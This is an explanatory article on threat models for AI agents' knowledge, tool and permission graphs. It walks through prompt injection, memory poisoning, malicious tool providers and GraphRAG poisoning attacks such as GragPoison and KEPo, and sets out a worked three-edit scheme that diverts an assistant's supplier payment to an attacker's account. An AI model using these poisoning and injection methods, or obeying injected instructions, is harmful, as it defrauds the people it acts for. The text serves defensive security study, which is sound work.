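# Threat models for the knowledge, tool and permission graphs that AI agents rely on

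## What graphs do AI agents rely on, and who can change them?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads, plans and calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task. At each step, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, then the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools into retrieval tools, which fetch information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by writing a file or sending an email. It also explains that programmers mostly fixed the order of steps in older software in advance, whereas an agent can choose its steps while it runs, based on whatever it has just read. Anyone who can change what the agent reads therefore has some influence over what it does next.

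A lot of that material comes as a graph, which consists of nodes that stand for things and links that each join two nodes. Links usually have a direction and a type, so "Ana belongs to Finance" and "Ana audits Finance" are different links between the same two nodes. A triple (s, r, o) is one link written out as subject, relation and object, and a graph of facts is a set of triples. A path is a chain of links in which each one starts at the node where the last one ended. Relational input is information that reaches an agent as a graph, with the links carrying part of the meaning. If someone redirects a link, every node is still there and looks fine, but the answer to a question may be different.

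A fictional purchasing assistant, built from ordinary parts, acts for Ana, who works in Finance. It consults a graph that holds the triple (Supplier A, is paid to, Account 1). The assistant has five tools: read_inbox, look_up_supplier, read_contract, send_email and send_payment. It has no authority of its own. It is allowed to make payments because Ana is, and she is allowed to because she belongs to the Finance group.

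### Knowledge, tools and permissions

A knowledge graph gives the agent facts, stored as entities and typed links between them. A company can maintain one by hand, like any other database, or have software build it. In GraphRAG (retrieval-augmented generation with a graph), a program turns documents into a knowledge graph and gives a language model the parts relevant to a question. According to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the original GraphRAG system groups entities into communities, has a model write a report on each community, and answers from those reports. The agent may therefore read only model-written prose about the entities and links in the graph.

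Graph memory applies the same idea to the agent's own experience. In AriGraph, a system reviewed in *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each new observation becomes a node, and a language model extracts triples from it to update the agent's store of facts. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) divides the life of such a memory into extraction, storage, retrieval and evolution (updating what is already stored).

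Updating is difficult because a fact may be true only for a certain period. If Supplier A changes banks in June, the triple about Account 1 is right for the spring invoices but wrong for the summer ones, even without an attack. Some memory systems attach dates to facts, or mark an old link invalid and keep it as history. These measures may not be enough. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can look up the correct fact and still act wrongly, because a plan it saved earlier can still name the old party.

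The tool graph sets out the possible actions. Its nodes are tools, and a link means that one tool's output can feed or trigger another. In some systems, the graph is an actual data structure. ControlLLM, a research system, searches a graph of tools and resource types for a chain that will complete the task. ToolNet, another research system, shows the model which tools are likely to follow the one it has just used, weighted by how strongly each is recommended, and adjusts the weights after completed runs. These links are suggestions that two tools fit together. Someone still has to check that the call makes sense at that moment and that the agent has permission to make it.

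Often there is only a catalogue and no such structure. The usual example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications connect to tools and data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes a basic arrangement in which developers expose their data through servers, and AI applications connect to those servers as clients. The later specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) calls the AI application the "host" and the connector inside it the "client". Ana's assistant would be the host, and it might reach her mail, the supplier records and the payment system through servers from three different companies.

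MCP is a widely used standard. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced a new version of the specification in July, reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. Many of those downloads come from automated builds, so the figure is a poor guide to how many agents are running.

When a client asks a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for its tools, the server returns a list. Each entry has a name, a description, an input schema and optionally an output schema, but no field records which tool may follow which. In the shopping cart example on the tools page of the MCP specification, one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, and the model has to pass that identifier to another tool to add an item. The protocol treats the identifier as an ordinary string. The tool graph here is therefore implicit, consisting of every case where one tool's output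 fits another's input, and a defender has to work it out before inspecting it.

The permission graph determines what the agent is allowed to do. Its nodes are users, groups, agents, credentials and resources, and its links record who may do what and who may act for whom. For example, the assistant acts for Ana by delegation, Ana belongs to Finance, and Finance may make payments. Permission systems differ in how they follow these links, but in most of them a person's authority comes from a path of links rather than a single link.

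The permission graph can shape the tool graph. An MCP server may list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so a colleague in Marketing might never see send_payment. Leaving a tool off the list is a weak safeguard by itself. The specification also recommends that servers that authenticate their callers check authorisation on every call that uses an identifier like the basket's. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on what agents load while they run, notes that developers frequently give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks will complete. Under least privilege, a program holds only the permissions its current task needs, so Ana's assistant would have much less access.

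### One legitimate payment

Ana asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from Supplier A. The assistant calls read_inbox and finds the invoice, which gives a supplier name and an amount. It passes the name to look_up_supplier, which starts at the node for Supplier A, follows the "is paid to" link and returns Account 1. It also passes the name to read_contract and finds that the agreed price matches the invoice. Then it calls send_payment with Account 1 and the amount.

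The payment system checks the permission graph before paying. The assistant acts for Ana, Ana belongs to Finance, and Finance may make payments, so the path is complete and the payment goes through. The assistant then takes the payment reference and sends Ana a confirmation with send_email.

The permission check established that Ana may make payments, but not that Account 1 belongs to Supplier A. That fact is stored in the knowledge graph, which the payment system did not check. If someone had replaced Account 1 with Account 2 in the knowledge graph beforehand, the lookup would still have worked, the price and permission checks would have passed, and the money would have gone to the wrong account. A stricter payment system could keep its own list of approved accounts, but that list would also need protection.

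The tools have a similar gap. Five tools make twenty ordered pairs, and this payment moved information along six of them: from the inbox to the supplier lookup, the contract and the payment; from both the lookup and the contract to the payment; and from the payment to the email. A plain catalogue doesn't mark those six as intended and the other fourteen as unintended. One of the fourteen runs from read_contract to send_email, which is sometimes normal and sometimes a leak.

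### Who can write to each graph

Very few of the people who can change these graphs would describe themselves as having write access to anything.

| Who | What they can change | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Document authors | Text that software later turns into facts or memories | Supplier A, which writes the invoices |
| Ordinary users | Graph memory, through what they tell the agent; in some systems, tool-graph weights, through use | A colleague who shares the assistant |
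| Database users | Triples, directly | Whoever maintains the supplier records, or has stolen their password |
| Tool providers | Tool names, descriptions, code and results | The company behind look_up_supplier |
| Administrators | Groups, roles, credentials and delegations | Whoever adds people to Finance |

Document authors can change a graph without an account on any system, because extraction software adds what they write to it. Yang and colleagues call this kind of attacker a runtime supplier, meaning someone who leaves material in wikis, code repositories, forums or tool registries, where it has no effect until an agent picks it up. In a purchasing department, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a search, since suppliers send documents every day and someone is supposed to read them.

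How much an ordinary user can write is less settled. Kim and colleagues attribute memory poisoning to internal attackers, people who already have access to the agent's components, and consider such access less practical to obtain. But Yang and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack that planted malicious records in an agent's memory through queries alone, with no privileged access. If an agent saves what people say to it, they can write to its memory by talking to it, so the insider label seems too narrow for such systems. A design like ToolNet's gives users a more limited way to make changes. Its weights change with completed runs, so anyone who generates enough runs, or can make a rival tool fail, could in principle shift which tools are recommended to the model.

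Tool providers can affect more than the table suggests. They write the descriptions that the model uses to choose tools, and an MCP server's list of tools may change over time, so the tools that Ana's company approved in spring may not be the ones that run in autumn. Providers can also label a tool, for example as read-only, but the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn in a March post that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway. A provider whose tool sits between the agent and the knowledge graph can also change what the agent receives without altering the graph. If look_up_supplier returns Account 2, the assistant works from Account 2 even if the database still holds Account 1.

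Administrators can change the permission graph directly. Most of their changes are routine, such as adding someone to a project, giving a group access to a folder, or issuing a credential to a new agent. Even if each change is reasonable when it is made, together they can create an access path that nobody intended.

The table leaves out one writer, the agent itself. An agent with graph memory writes to the graph whenever it learns something from an email, document or tool result. Someone who writes an email can therefore add to the graph without having an account on it, because the agent makes the change using its own credentials.

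### False facts and injected instructions

Someone who can write to what an agent reads can do two quite different things with it.

The first is prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content such as an invoice, and the agent follows them as if Ana had given them. This works because, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

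The second is a false fact. The attacker changes the triple to (Supplier A, is paid to, Account 2) and gives no instructions. Ana's request, the model and its system prompt are all unchanged. The assistant looks up the account and pays it, as it was built to do. Kim and colleagues classify this as malicious data injection, separate from prompt injection, and one of their examples is an attacker who supplies the values for sensitive financial parameters. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for knowledge graphs and defines its attack as one that produces "incorrect conclusions through correct reasoning".

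The two attacks need different defences. Prompt injection would not work on a model that obeyed only its user, but the false account number would work as well as before. A filter that scans incoming text for hidden commands would also miss the false triple, because it contains no command. Checking every account against an independent record would catch the triple, but it would not stop an injected instruction to email the contract to a stranger.

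False facts and commands can be hard to tell apart. A model receives both in the same stream of text, and the attacker that Yang and colleagues describe exploits the way retrieved data can end up working as a command. One poisoned document can carry both. Some facts are also about procedure. A triple that links Supplier A to a policy of payment without approval has the form of a claim, but its whole effect is on what the agent does. One way to classify such cases is to imagine a careful clerk in the assistant's place who takes orders only from Ana. She would ignore a command in an invoice, but she would probably act on the approval policy if the company's own records contained it, so the policy belongs with the false facts.

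## What does a threat model for a graph specify, and what do single-node models leave out?

A threat model states what an attacker wants and what the attacker can do to get it. Security claims mean little without one. Ana's assistant might cope well with a supplier who sends misleading invoices but have no protection against a clerk with a database password, so whether it resists poisoning depends on the attacker.

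### Goal, knowledge, write access, budget and timing

Researchers who attack graphs usually describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. For agents, it helps to split capability into write access, budget and timing, because a company controls each one differently.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two attacker goals: targeted attacks aim at one wrong answer chosen in advance, while untargeted attacks succeed with any wrong answer. The goal affects how an attack is scored. If a thief wants a poisoned assistant to pay Account 2 and it wrongly pays Account 3, the attack counts as a success by the untargeted measure even though the thief gains nothing.

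A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the graph, the model that reads it and the questions people will ask. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) treats these separately, since an attacker may know a lot about one and nothing about another. Many experiments assume the attacker knows the whole graph, because that is the worst case for the defender. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but the results are weak evidence of how often real attackers would succeed.

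Write access specifies which nodes and links the attacker can add, alter or delete. Supplier A can add new triples by writing invoices, but it can't delete old ones. The budget limits how many changes the attacker can make. Papers mostly measure this in links, but in a company the attacker is more likely to be limited by the number of plausible documents or approvals it can get.

Timing is when the changes happen relative to training, the agent's queries and any checks. If the company audits its supplier records on the first of each month, and an attacker alters a link on the second and restores it on the thirtieth, every audit will miss the change.

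### Attacks on graph neural networks

Much of this vocabulary comes from work on graph neural networks, which classify each node using its own features and those of its neighbours. A typical task is to predict the topic of every paper in a citation network from the known topics of a few. Experiments in this field usually attack a two-layer graph convolutional network, which mixes in information from neighbours twice. In simplified form, its scores are Â²XW, where X holds the nodes' features, Â is a normalised table of the links and W holds the learned weights. Because Â is squared, anything within two links of a node can affect its label.

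Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced an attack on such models called Nettack. It has one target node, whose label the attacker wants to change, and a set of attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. Every changed feature must belong to an attacker node, and every changed link must touch one. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the target is outside the set and the attacker works through other nodes, much as a fraudster might use hijacked accounts to change how a website classifies an account he doesn't control. The budget Δ covers both kinds of change:

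changed features + changed links ≤ Δ

In the main tests, Δ was the target's number of links plus two, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. Nettack also had to keep the distribution of links per node almost the same, and could add a feature to a node only if that feature was likely to occur with the node's existing ones.

The attack trains a simplified copy of the classifier and uses it to score every permitted change. It keeps the change that most favours a wrong label over the right one, then repeats until the budget runs out. The researchers then trained the full classifier on the altered graph. On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, the classifier labelled 90% of the targets correctly with a clean graph and 1% after a direct attack. Influencer attacks through five neighbours left 67% correct. A cruder method that attached random links to the target itself did slightly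 more damage, leaving 61% correct.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which aims to make the classifier wrong as often as possible across the whole graph rather than on a single target node. It treats the links as settings of the training process and estimates how flipping each one would affect the error after training. Changing 5% of Cora-ML's links, about 400, raised the error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, another citation network, changing the same percentage left the classifier less accurate than a simple model that ignored the links.

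One of their experiments shows why a threat model should specify when an attack takes effect. They altered a quarter of Cora-ML's links and measured the effects on training and on use separately. A classifier trained on the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the corrupted one. A classifier trained on the corrupted graph scored only 52%, even on the clean graph, so nearly all the harm came through training. When an agent looks up a triple, by contrast, no training comes between the edit and the answer. The change takes effect at the next lookup and lasts until someone restores the triple, though restoring it doesn't reverse any payment made in the meantime.

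Few attackers can edit other people's links at will. In *TDGIA*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied node injection, in which the attacker can add nodes and connect them to the graph but can't change existing links or attributes. This is much like opening fake accounts on a social network. The attacker's budget then has to limit how unusual each fake node can look. *GANI* (2022) gives each fake node as many features as the average real node and as many links as a randomly chosen real node, capped at twice the average number of links.

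### Poisoned facts and path queries

Researchers had to design separate attacks for knowledge graphs because the links in these graphs have types. A knowledge-graph embedding assigns a list of numbers, or vector, to each entity and relation, so that software can estimate whether a missing fact is likely to be true. In TransE, one embedding method, the triple (h, r, t) states that entity h has relation r to entity t, and it is plausible if the vector for h plus the vector for r is close to the vector for t.

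In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) added or deleted a fixed number of triples to lower the plausibility of a chosen target triple. Their direct attacks changed triples involving the target's own entities, while their indirect attacks changed triples about other entities nearby and relied on training to spread the effect. On WN18, a graph of relations between words, TransE ranked the correct entity in its top ten for 70% of the target facts. One well-chosen direct deletion per target reduced this to 26%, whereas five indirect deletions reduced it only to 68%.

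Indirect attacks appeal to attackers because they are hard to find. A person who checks only the triples about the entities in question sees nothing wrong, and each extra link of distance multiplies the number of triples to check. Judging by the WN18 results, though, an indirect attack loses most of the effect of a direct one.

Xi and colleagues studied attacks on questions that follow several links, rather than on single facts. In their attack, ROAR, the attacker chooses a pattern to target in questions and a preferred answer. In one medical test, the pattern ran from "sore throat" through any diagnosis to a treatment, and the preferred answer was throat lozenges. The attacker can add false triples to the graph and plant "bait evidence", which leads the user to put misleading conditions into the question. For example, a malware author could give a program an extra behaviour for analysts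 to notice.

The attacker in the medical test had a copy of half the graph's facts and knew what type of embedding the system used, but not the details of the model. Throat lozenges appeared in the top five answers for 10% of the target questions before the attack, 86% after the false triples alone and 97% with the bait evidence as well. Answers to other questions hardly changed, so routine accuracy tests would probably have missed the attack. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), an earlier paper on ROAR, limited the attacker in its cyber-threat test to adding 100 false triples to the graph and two extra lines of evidence to a question.

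### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A failed attack proves little about a defence, since a better attack might work. For this reason, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) adapted existing attacks to get around the defences it tested. A robustness certificate goes further. It is a proof that, for a particular classifier f, graph G and node v, no permitted set of changes can alter the label:

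f(G′, v) = f(G, v) for every graph G′ within Δ permitted changes of G

A certificate proves that a label is stable under all permitted changes, including those made by attacks nobody has invented yet, but the label may still be wrong. A certificate for three changed links doesn't cover a fourth link or a changed feature. If the proof assumes a classifier that has already been trained, it doesn't cover even three links changed before training. Some certificates rely on random sampling and hold only with a stated high probability. The lack of a certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists, because the proof method may be too crude to rule one out.

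A plain lookup has no robustness to certify. The assistant's answer to "which account is Supplier A paid to?" comes from a single triple, so one change is always enough to alter it. The company could create a guarantee by keeping three copies of the account number and using the number that appears in at least two. The answer would then survive a change to any one copy. But if the same administrator can write to all three copies, a budget of one change is unrealistic, and the guarantee is of little use against that administrator.

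### Two meanings of "single-node"

People who call the older threat models "single-node" may mean that the attacker alters one node or targets one node. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses the first sense, since its attacker adds one malicious node. Nettack is single-node in the second sense, which the review *Adversarial Attacks in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also uses when it describes graph attacks before Metattack as aimed at a single victim node. An influencer attack that alters five nodes to change the label of one is single-node only in the second sense. Metattack is not single-node in either sense.

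Later work has kept Nettack's framing. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), another review, adopted the split between direct and influencer attacks as a general category, and *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) still uses one target node and a fixed number of influencers.

Nettack allows several changes and Metattack allows hundreds, but these models mostly lack a sequence of actions. Nettack and Metattack compute their changes one at a time, but the victim receives only the finished graph. Zhang and colleagues inserted all their changes at once. Some newer methods treat node injection as a sequential decision problem, according to *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), and an attacker can learn from the victim's scores along the way. However, a classifier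 that returns scores doesn't change which actions the attacker can take next.

An agent's actions can change what it faces at the next step, as when it sends an email or saves a memory. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026) similarly argues that research on adversarial robustness commonly assumes altered inputs to a static model, while an agent's behaviour develops through feedback.

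Single-node models also leave out changes in authority. Nettack fixes the attacker nodes at the start, so it doesn't cover a person who gains new powers partway through by joining a group at work. The attacker's goal is also usually a label or a ranking, not a path that ends in an action. ROAR is a partial exception because its attacker chooses a pattern of links, but the result is still an answer to a question. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' definition of Oracle Poisoning includes an agent with tools, but it compares the agent's conclusions before and after a single batch of changes.

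### A model with several steps

A threat model can include all of this if it describes a system that moves from state to state. The notation here is specific to this example, but checking whether a system can reach a bad state is an old idea in computer science. At step t, the state is

sₜ = (Kₜ, Tₜ, Pₜ, cₜ)

where K is the knowledge graph, T is the tool graph, P is the permission graph and c is the agent's context, meaning everything it has read and done in the task so far, including the results of its tool calls.

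M(s) is the set of edits that the attacker can make in state s. It depends on the state because one edit can make another possible. An edit that needs approval belongs in M(s) if the request would pass the approver's check. N(s) is the set of states that the agent's next step could produce. There may be several, since a language model's output can vary between runs. F is the set of forbidden states, such as those in which the assistant has paid the wrong account.

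An attack is a sequence s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ that ends in F, where each step is either an edit from M or an agent step from N, and at most B steps are edits. The system is safe against this attacker if no such sequence exists. A local check accepts or rejects each edit on its own, so every edit can pass and the sequence can still end in F.

A robustness certificate is a special case. The attacker makes all the changes first, the "agent" then takes one step, which is to label a node, and F contains the states where the label has changed.

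Nobody can list every step that a language model might take, so to prove that a real agent is safe from an attack, a defender can assume that the model might make any call its tools and permissions allow, then show that F still cannot be reached. This standard is demanding and may rule out useful behaviour. Most experiments instead run an attack many times and report the attack success rate, which estimates the chance that this particular attack reaches F, though a cleverer attacker might succeed more often.

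F also has to describe the world rather than the contents of the graph. If the company defined a wrong payment as one that conflicts with the knowledge graph, an attacker could make any payment count as correct by editing that graph.

### Three edits to Ana's supplier records

Suppose Ana's company lets nobody change the link between Supplier A and Account 1 without phoning Supplier A, and its payment system sends money only to companies that Finance has permission to pay. The company also accepts factoring, an ordinary arrangement in which a supplier sells its invoices to a finance company, which then collects the money. If a supplier's record has an "is billed through" link, look_up_supplier follows it before looking for an account.

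The attacker owns Company B, a real business with a real bank account, Account 2, and has no login to any of Ana's systems.

| Edit | Link added | Local check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge graph: (Company B, is paid to, Account 2) | Does the account belong to this company? | Pass: the bank confirms it |
| 2 | Knowledge graph: (Supplier A, is billed through, Company B) | Are both companies registered, and is this type of link valid between them? | Pass: both are registered, and the company accepts factoring |
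| 3 | Permission graph: (Finance, may pay, Company B) | Is this a registered company with a confirmed account? | Pass: edit 1 made it one |

The attacker makes the first edit by filling in the supplier registration form. The second comes from a letter announcing a factoring arrangement, which extraction software turns into a triple. For the third, the attacker applies for Company B to become an approved payee. Only the second edit is false. The order matters because edits 2 and 3 would both fail their checks if Company B were not already registered, so neither is in M(s₀).

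Ana then asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice from Supplier A. The lookup starts at Supplier A, follows the billing link to Company B and returns Account 2. The price matches the contract. The payment system finds a complete path from Ana through Finance to Company B and sends the money, which puts the system in F. The locked link to Account 1 stayed correct, but the lookup never reached it.

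The attacker needs all three edits. Without the registration, there is no Account 2 for the lookup to find. Without the billing link, the lookup returns Account 1, and without the permission, the payment system rejects the payment.

An older model could find part of this attack. Given a budget of two links and the goal of changing the lookup's answer, a search of the knowledge graph would find edits 1 and 2. But the model could not represent the permission, the payment or why registration has to come first.

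A phone call to Supplier A about edit 2 would have stopped the attack. But the company made such calls only for changes to account numbers, and the billing link doesn't contain one. The link affects payments only because it lies on the path from an invoice to an account.

### Attackers by what they can write

Attackers differ mainly in which edits they can make before any of their moves make others possible. The document publisher in the table below follows Liang and colleagues, whose attackers can't see the graph and have to guess its entities and links from the questions they target. The database writer follows Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues.

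Some attackers fit several rows, such as the owner of Company B, who publishes a document and also gets a permission changed. Attackers can also move between rows. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that programs on a user's computer may inherit the user's saved credentials, which can give an outsider an insider's access.

| Attacker | What they can write at the start | What they can't write directly | When it takes effect |
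|---|---|---|---|
| Document publisher | Text that software may turn into triples | Existing triples, extraction software, the model | When the system next updates its graph |
| Shared-memory user | Statements and task records that the agent saves | The stored memory itself, except through the agent | When the agent recalls the entry, perhaps for someone else |
| Database writer | Nodes, links and their properties, including deletions | Tool definitions, the system prompt, the model | At the next query |
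| Tool provider | The tool's description, code and results | Other providers' tools, and graphs the tool can only read | When the agent next loads or calls the tool |
| Tool-output attacker | Content that an honest tool fetches, such as a web page or email | The tool's code and description | During the task, once the agent reads it |
| Permission changer | Memberships, grants and delegations, directly or by request | Facts in the knowledge graph, tool code | At the next permission check |

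## How can planted documents corrupt a knowledge graph?

A document publisher can only add text, such as the forged factoring letter in Ana's case, for a GraphRAG system to read later. But the software that turns text into a graph loses much of what it reads or gives it less weight than other text, so a planted claim may never reach an answer.

### Where a false claim gets in, and where it gets lost

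Suppose Ana's company uses GraphRAG to build its supplier graph, and an attacker publishes a page that falsely lists Account 2 as Supplier A's account. The software first splits every document into short passages called chunks. A language model then reads each chunk and lists its entities and relations, with a description of each. The false claim enters the graph if the model lists a link from Supplier A to Account 2.

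Planted passages don't always corrupt the graph. Liang and colleagues found that the model may leave out the part of a planted passage that matters. When the true and false versions appear together, it also tends to record the true one. This probably protects public facts better than a private account number, which the model can't check against anything else.

Next, the software merges mentions of the same entity into one node. If the page uses Supplier A's usual name, the false link is attached to the real node alongside the true link. If the name is unusual, the software may create a second node for Supplier A that few questions reach. The true link survives in either case, because publishing a page can only add links to the graph.

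A lone false claim can also easily get lost at the next stage, in the summary of a large community. A cluster of false claims that support one another is more likely to influence the summary.

When Ana asks a question, the system searches the graph in one of two ways. Local search starts from the entities whose descriptions best match the question, then collects their relations, community summaries and original text chunks. In the version Liang and colleagues describe, local search prefers relations that join two selected entities, then those whose entities have many links, so a new node with a single link ranks low. Global search compares the question with the community summaries, so a small amount of planted text has less influence. The answering model may still receive both accounts and have to choose between them.

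### Why attacks on plain text retrieval do worse

PoisonedRAG is an attack on systems that store passages as text and retrieve those most similar to the question. The attacker writes a passage that states the question and then gives a false answer. The system retrieves the passage because it contains the question.

Liang and colleagues tested the attack on plain retrieval, GraphRAG and LightRAG, a lighter system that also builds a graph. On MuSiQue, a public set of multi-fact questions, plain retrieval gave wrong answers 88% of the time, compared with 58% for GraphRAG and 60% for LightRAG. The gap between plain retrieval and the graph systems was similar for cyber-security questions but only about 10 to 13 points for geographical and medical ones.

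In one example, a system looking for a way to mitigate the malware Stuxnet has to follow one link from Stuxnet to the technique it uses and another from that technique to a countermeasure. PoisonedRAG links Stuxnet directly to a wrong countermeasure. The false claim is then attached to a poorly connected node, while the correct path passes through well-connected ones.

Prompt injection has a different problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *KEPo* that a command to ignore earlier instructions contains no meaningful entities or relations, so the software has nothing to add to the graph. This is a good argument about the graph itself, but local search can also pass original text chunks to the answering model, and those could contain the command.

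In *LogicPoison*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues also describe GraphRAG as resistant to text poisoning and prompt injection, but find that an attacker can get around this by corrupting the graph's logical connections. Even against PoisonedRAG, GraphRAG is only relatively resistant, since more than half of the MuSiQue answers were wrong.

### GragPoison: one false link for several questions

Liang and colleagues designed the GragPoison attack to exploit the graph's structure. The questions "How can Stuxnet be mitigated?" and "How can Stuxnet be detected?" both depend on the link between Stuxnet and its technique, DLL injection. If an attacker gets the system to link Stuxnet to another technique instead, both answers will be wrong.

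The attacker can't see the graph, so they use a language model to infer from the target questions which links the answers probably depend on. The attack then picks the link needed for the most questions, removes those questions from the list and repeats until every question is covered.

For each chosen link, the attacker publishes text describing a competing link that differs only in the entity at the far end. The wording stays close to a description of the true link so that it matches the same questions. A cover story says the link changed after a certain date and explains why the old one no longer holds. More planted text connects the false entity to five supporting entities and connects those to the original subject, which gives the false entity more links and a larger presence in its community.

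By default, the attack used three versions of each false link and five supporting texts, each limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each planted link served about three MuSiQue questions on average, so the attack needed about 122 tokens per question, compared with 148 for PoisonedRAG.

When GPT-4o wrote the planted text and GPT-4o-mini ran GraphRAG, the attack succeeded about 76% of the time on the geographical and medical questions, 89% on MuSiQue and 96% on cyber-security. Each dataset had roughly 300 questions. When the attacker knew which part of the graph each question used, the success rate rose to 91% on MuSiQue and 98% on cyber-security.

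Removing the dates from the cover story lowered success by 18 points on average, more than removing any other part. Liang and colleagues chose dates later than the end of the model's training data, which gave the model less reason to rely on what it had learned. Success also rose steeply as the number of supporting links increased from zero to three, then levelled off at about five.

The formula for these untargeted rates counts every wrong answer, including those the system would have given without an attack. In a separate targeted test, which counts only the wrong answer the attacker chose, GragPoison scored between 74% and 95%. PoisonedRAG's rates are identical in both tests on all four datasets. This could only be right if every wrong answer was the one the attacker chose, so the targeted comparison needs some caution.

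### KEPo: a false fact with a history

The answering model may reject a planted claim that flatly contradicts a true fact. KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) avoids this by presenting the true fact as an earlier stage of knowledge, so the planted claim looks like an update. The attacker can publish on sites that the system crawls, question the system and see its answers, but can't inspect the graph or the model.

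The attacker asks the system the target question, then has a language model write a short history around the system's normal answer. The history opens with neutral background, presents the true answer as what people used to believe, explains why it came into doubt, and ends with the false answer as the latest finding from a credible-looking source. Because the text mentions the true fact and the entities usually linked to it, the false fact joins a well-connected part of the graph.

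For Ana's company, such a page might say that Supplier A used Account 1 until a reorganisation and then moved to Account 2. Software that tracks when facts change could make this worse by recording Account 1, the correct account, as out of date.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect with a measure called conditional perplexity, which is how surprising a text Y is, per token, to a reader who already has X:

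C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here |Y| is the number of tokens in Y, and a higher score means a more surprising text. Let T be the true fact, F the false one and H the invented history that leads from T to F. The probability of the planted text is

p(H, F | T) = p(H | T) × p(F | H, T)

They assume that the last factor is close to 1, because the history leads to F. They also assume that the history is more probable than the false claim alone, so the score goes down.

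Part of that fall comes from length alone. If H is as long as F, the text doubles in length, and the score drops to its square root, say from 100 to 10, even if the probability stays the same. The retrieval steps described above also don't compute this score. The experiments are better evidence. On story questions in LightRAG, removing both stretches of invented history cut local-search success from 63% to 37%.

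The main tests used MuSiQue and two newer datasets, one of stories and one of cancer guidelines. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the answer supported the attacker's chosen claim without contradicting it. KEPo planted one text per target, and PoisonedRAG planted five. The table gives average success rates over the three datasets.

| System | PoisonedRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text retrieval | 80% | 80% |
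| GraphRAG, local search | 40% | 72% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 11% | 32% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33% | 65% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27% | 50% |
| HippoRAG 2, another graph-based system | 46% | 62% |

KEPo regained much of the attack success that PoisonedRAG lost against knowledge graphs, but global search still cut its success sharply. On MuSiQue, GraphRAG's global search gave the attacker's answer only about 10% of the time. The GraphRAG results come from nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version whose global search works differently from the original's. KEPo's success rose with the length of the planted text up to about 100 words, then levelled off. A variant that links several false histories together raised success by only a percentage point or two.

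### Changing a few words in a trusted document

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who edits text the system already trusts, such as a Wikipedia page. This requires more access than publishing a new page, although the difference may be small on an open wiki.

Their targeted attack aims to control the answers to chosen questions. The attacker picks an entity involved in the question and scores every community that contains it:

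V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D measures how many links the entity has within the community, C measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other entities, and L is the length of the community's summary. A community scores high when the entity is central to it and its summary is short, which leaves the attacker little text to outweigh. Within the highest-scoring community, the attacker finds the chunks about the entity and its direct neighbours, ranks them and has GPT-4o rewrite the top few. The ranking gives the most weight to an entity's importance in the graph, then to similarity with the question, then to emotional tone.

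The attack succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*, 91.2% about Japan's asset price bubble and 89.5% about the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The success rate was 56% with one chunk rewritten and 91% with three. Each test used a graph built from a single document and only 20 to 30 questions, so one question changes a rate by three to five percentage points.

Wen and colleagues describe an attacker who can't see the constructed graph, but the scores depend on the graph's links and summaries. An attacker with all the source text could build a copy of the graph, which is practical for a Wikipedia page but much harder for a company's private files. Chen and colleagues excluded the work from their comparison because it requires full access to the database.

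The untargeted attack, which isn't aimed at any particular question, weakens the clues that connect different mentions of an entity, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a vague phrase or changing the form of a name. Each sentence still reads normally, but the software no longer recognises that two passages are about the same entity. It then creates several nodes for that entity instead of one, which breaks the paths that ran through the single node.

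The attack changed 60 words in the Wikipedia page about the Russo-Ukrainian War. GraphRAG's graph went from 347 nodes to 327 and from 379 links to 390, a change small enough that a size check would probably have missed it. But only 28% of the original links survived. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% in GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% in LightRAG, while ordinary synonym swaps left it at 85% in both. The measure of graph damage lacks a control. Extraction can vary between runs, so two graphs built from the same clean text might also differ.

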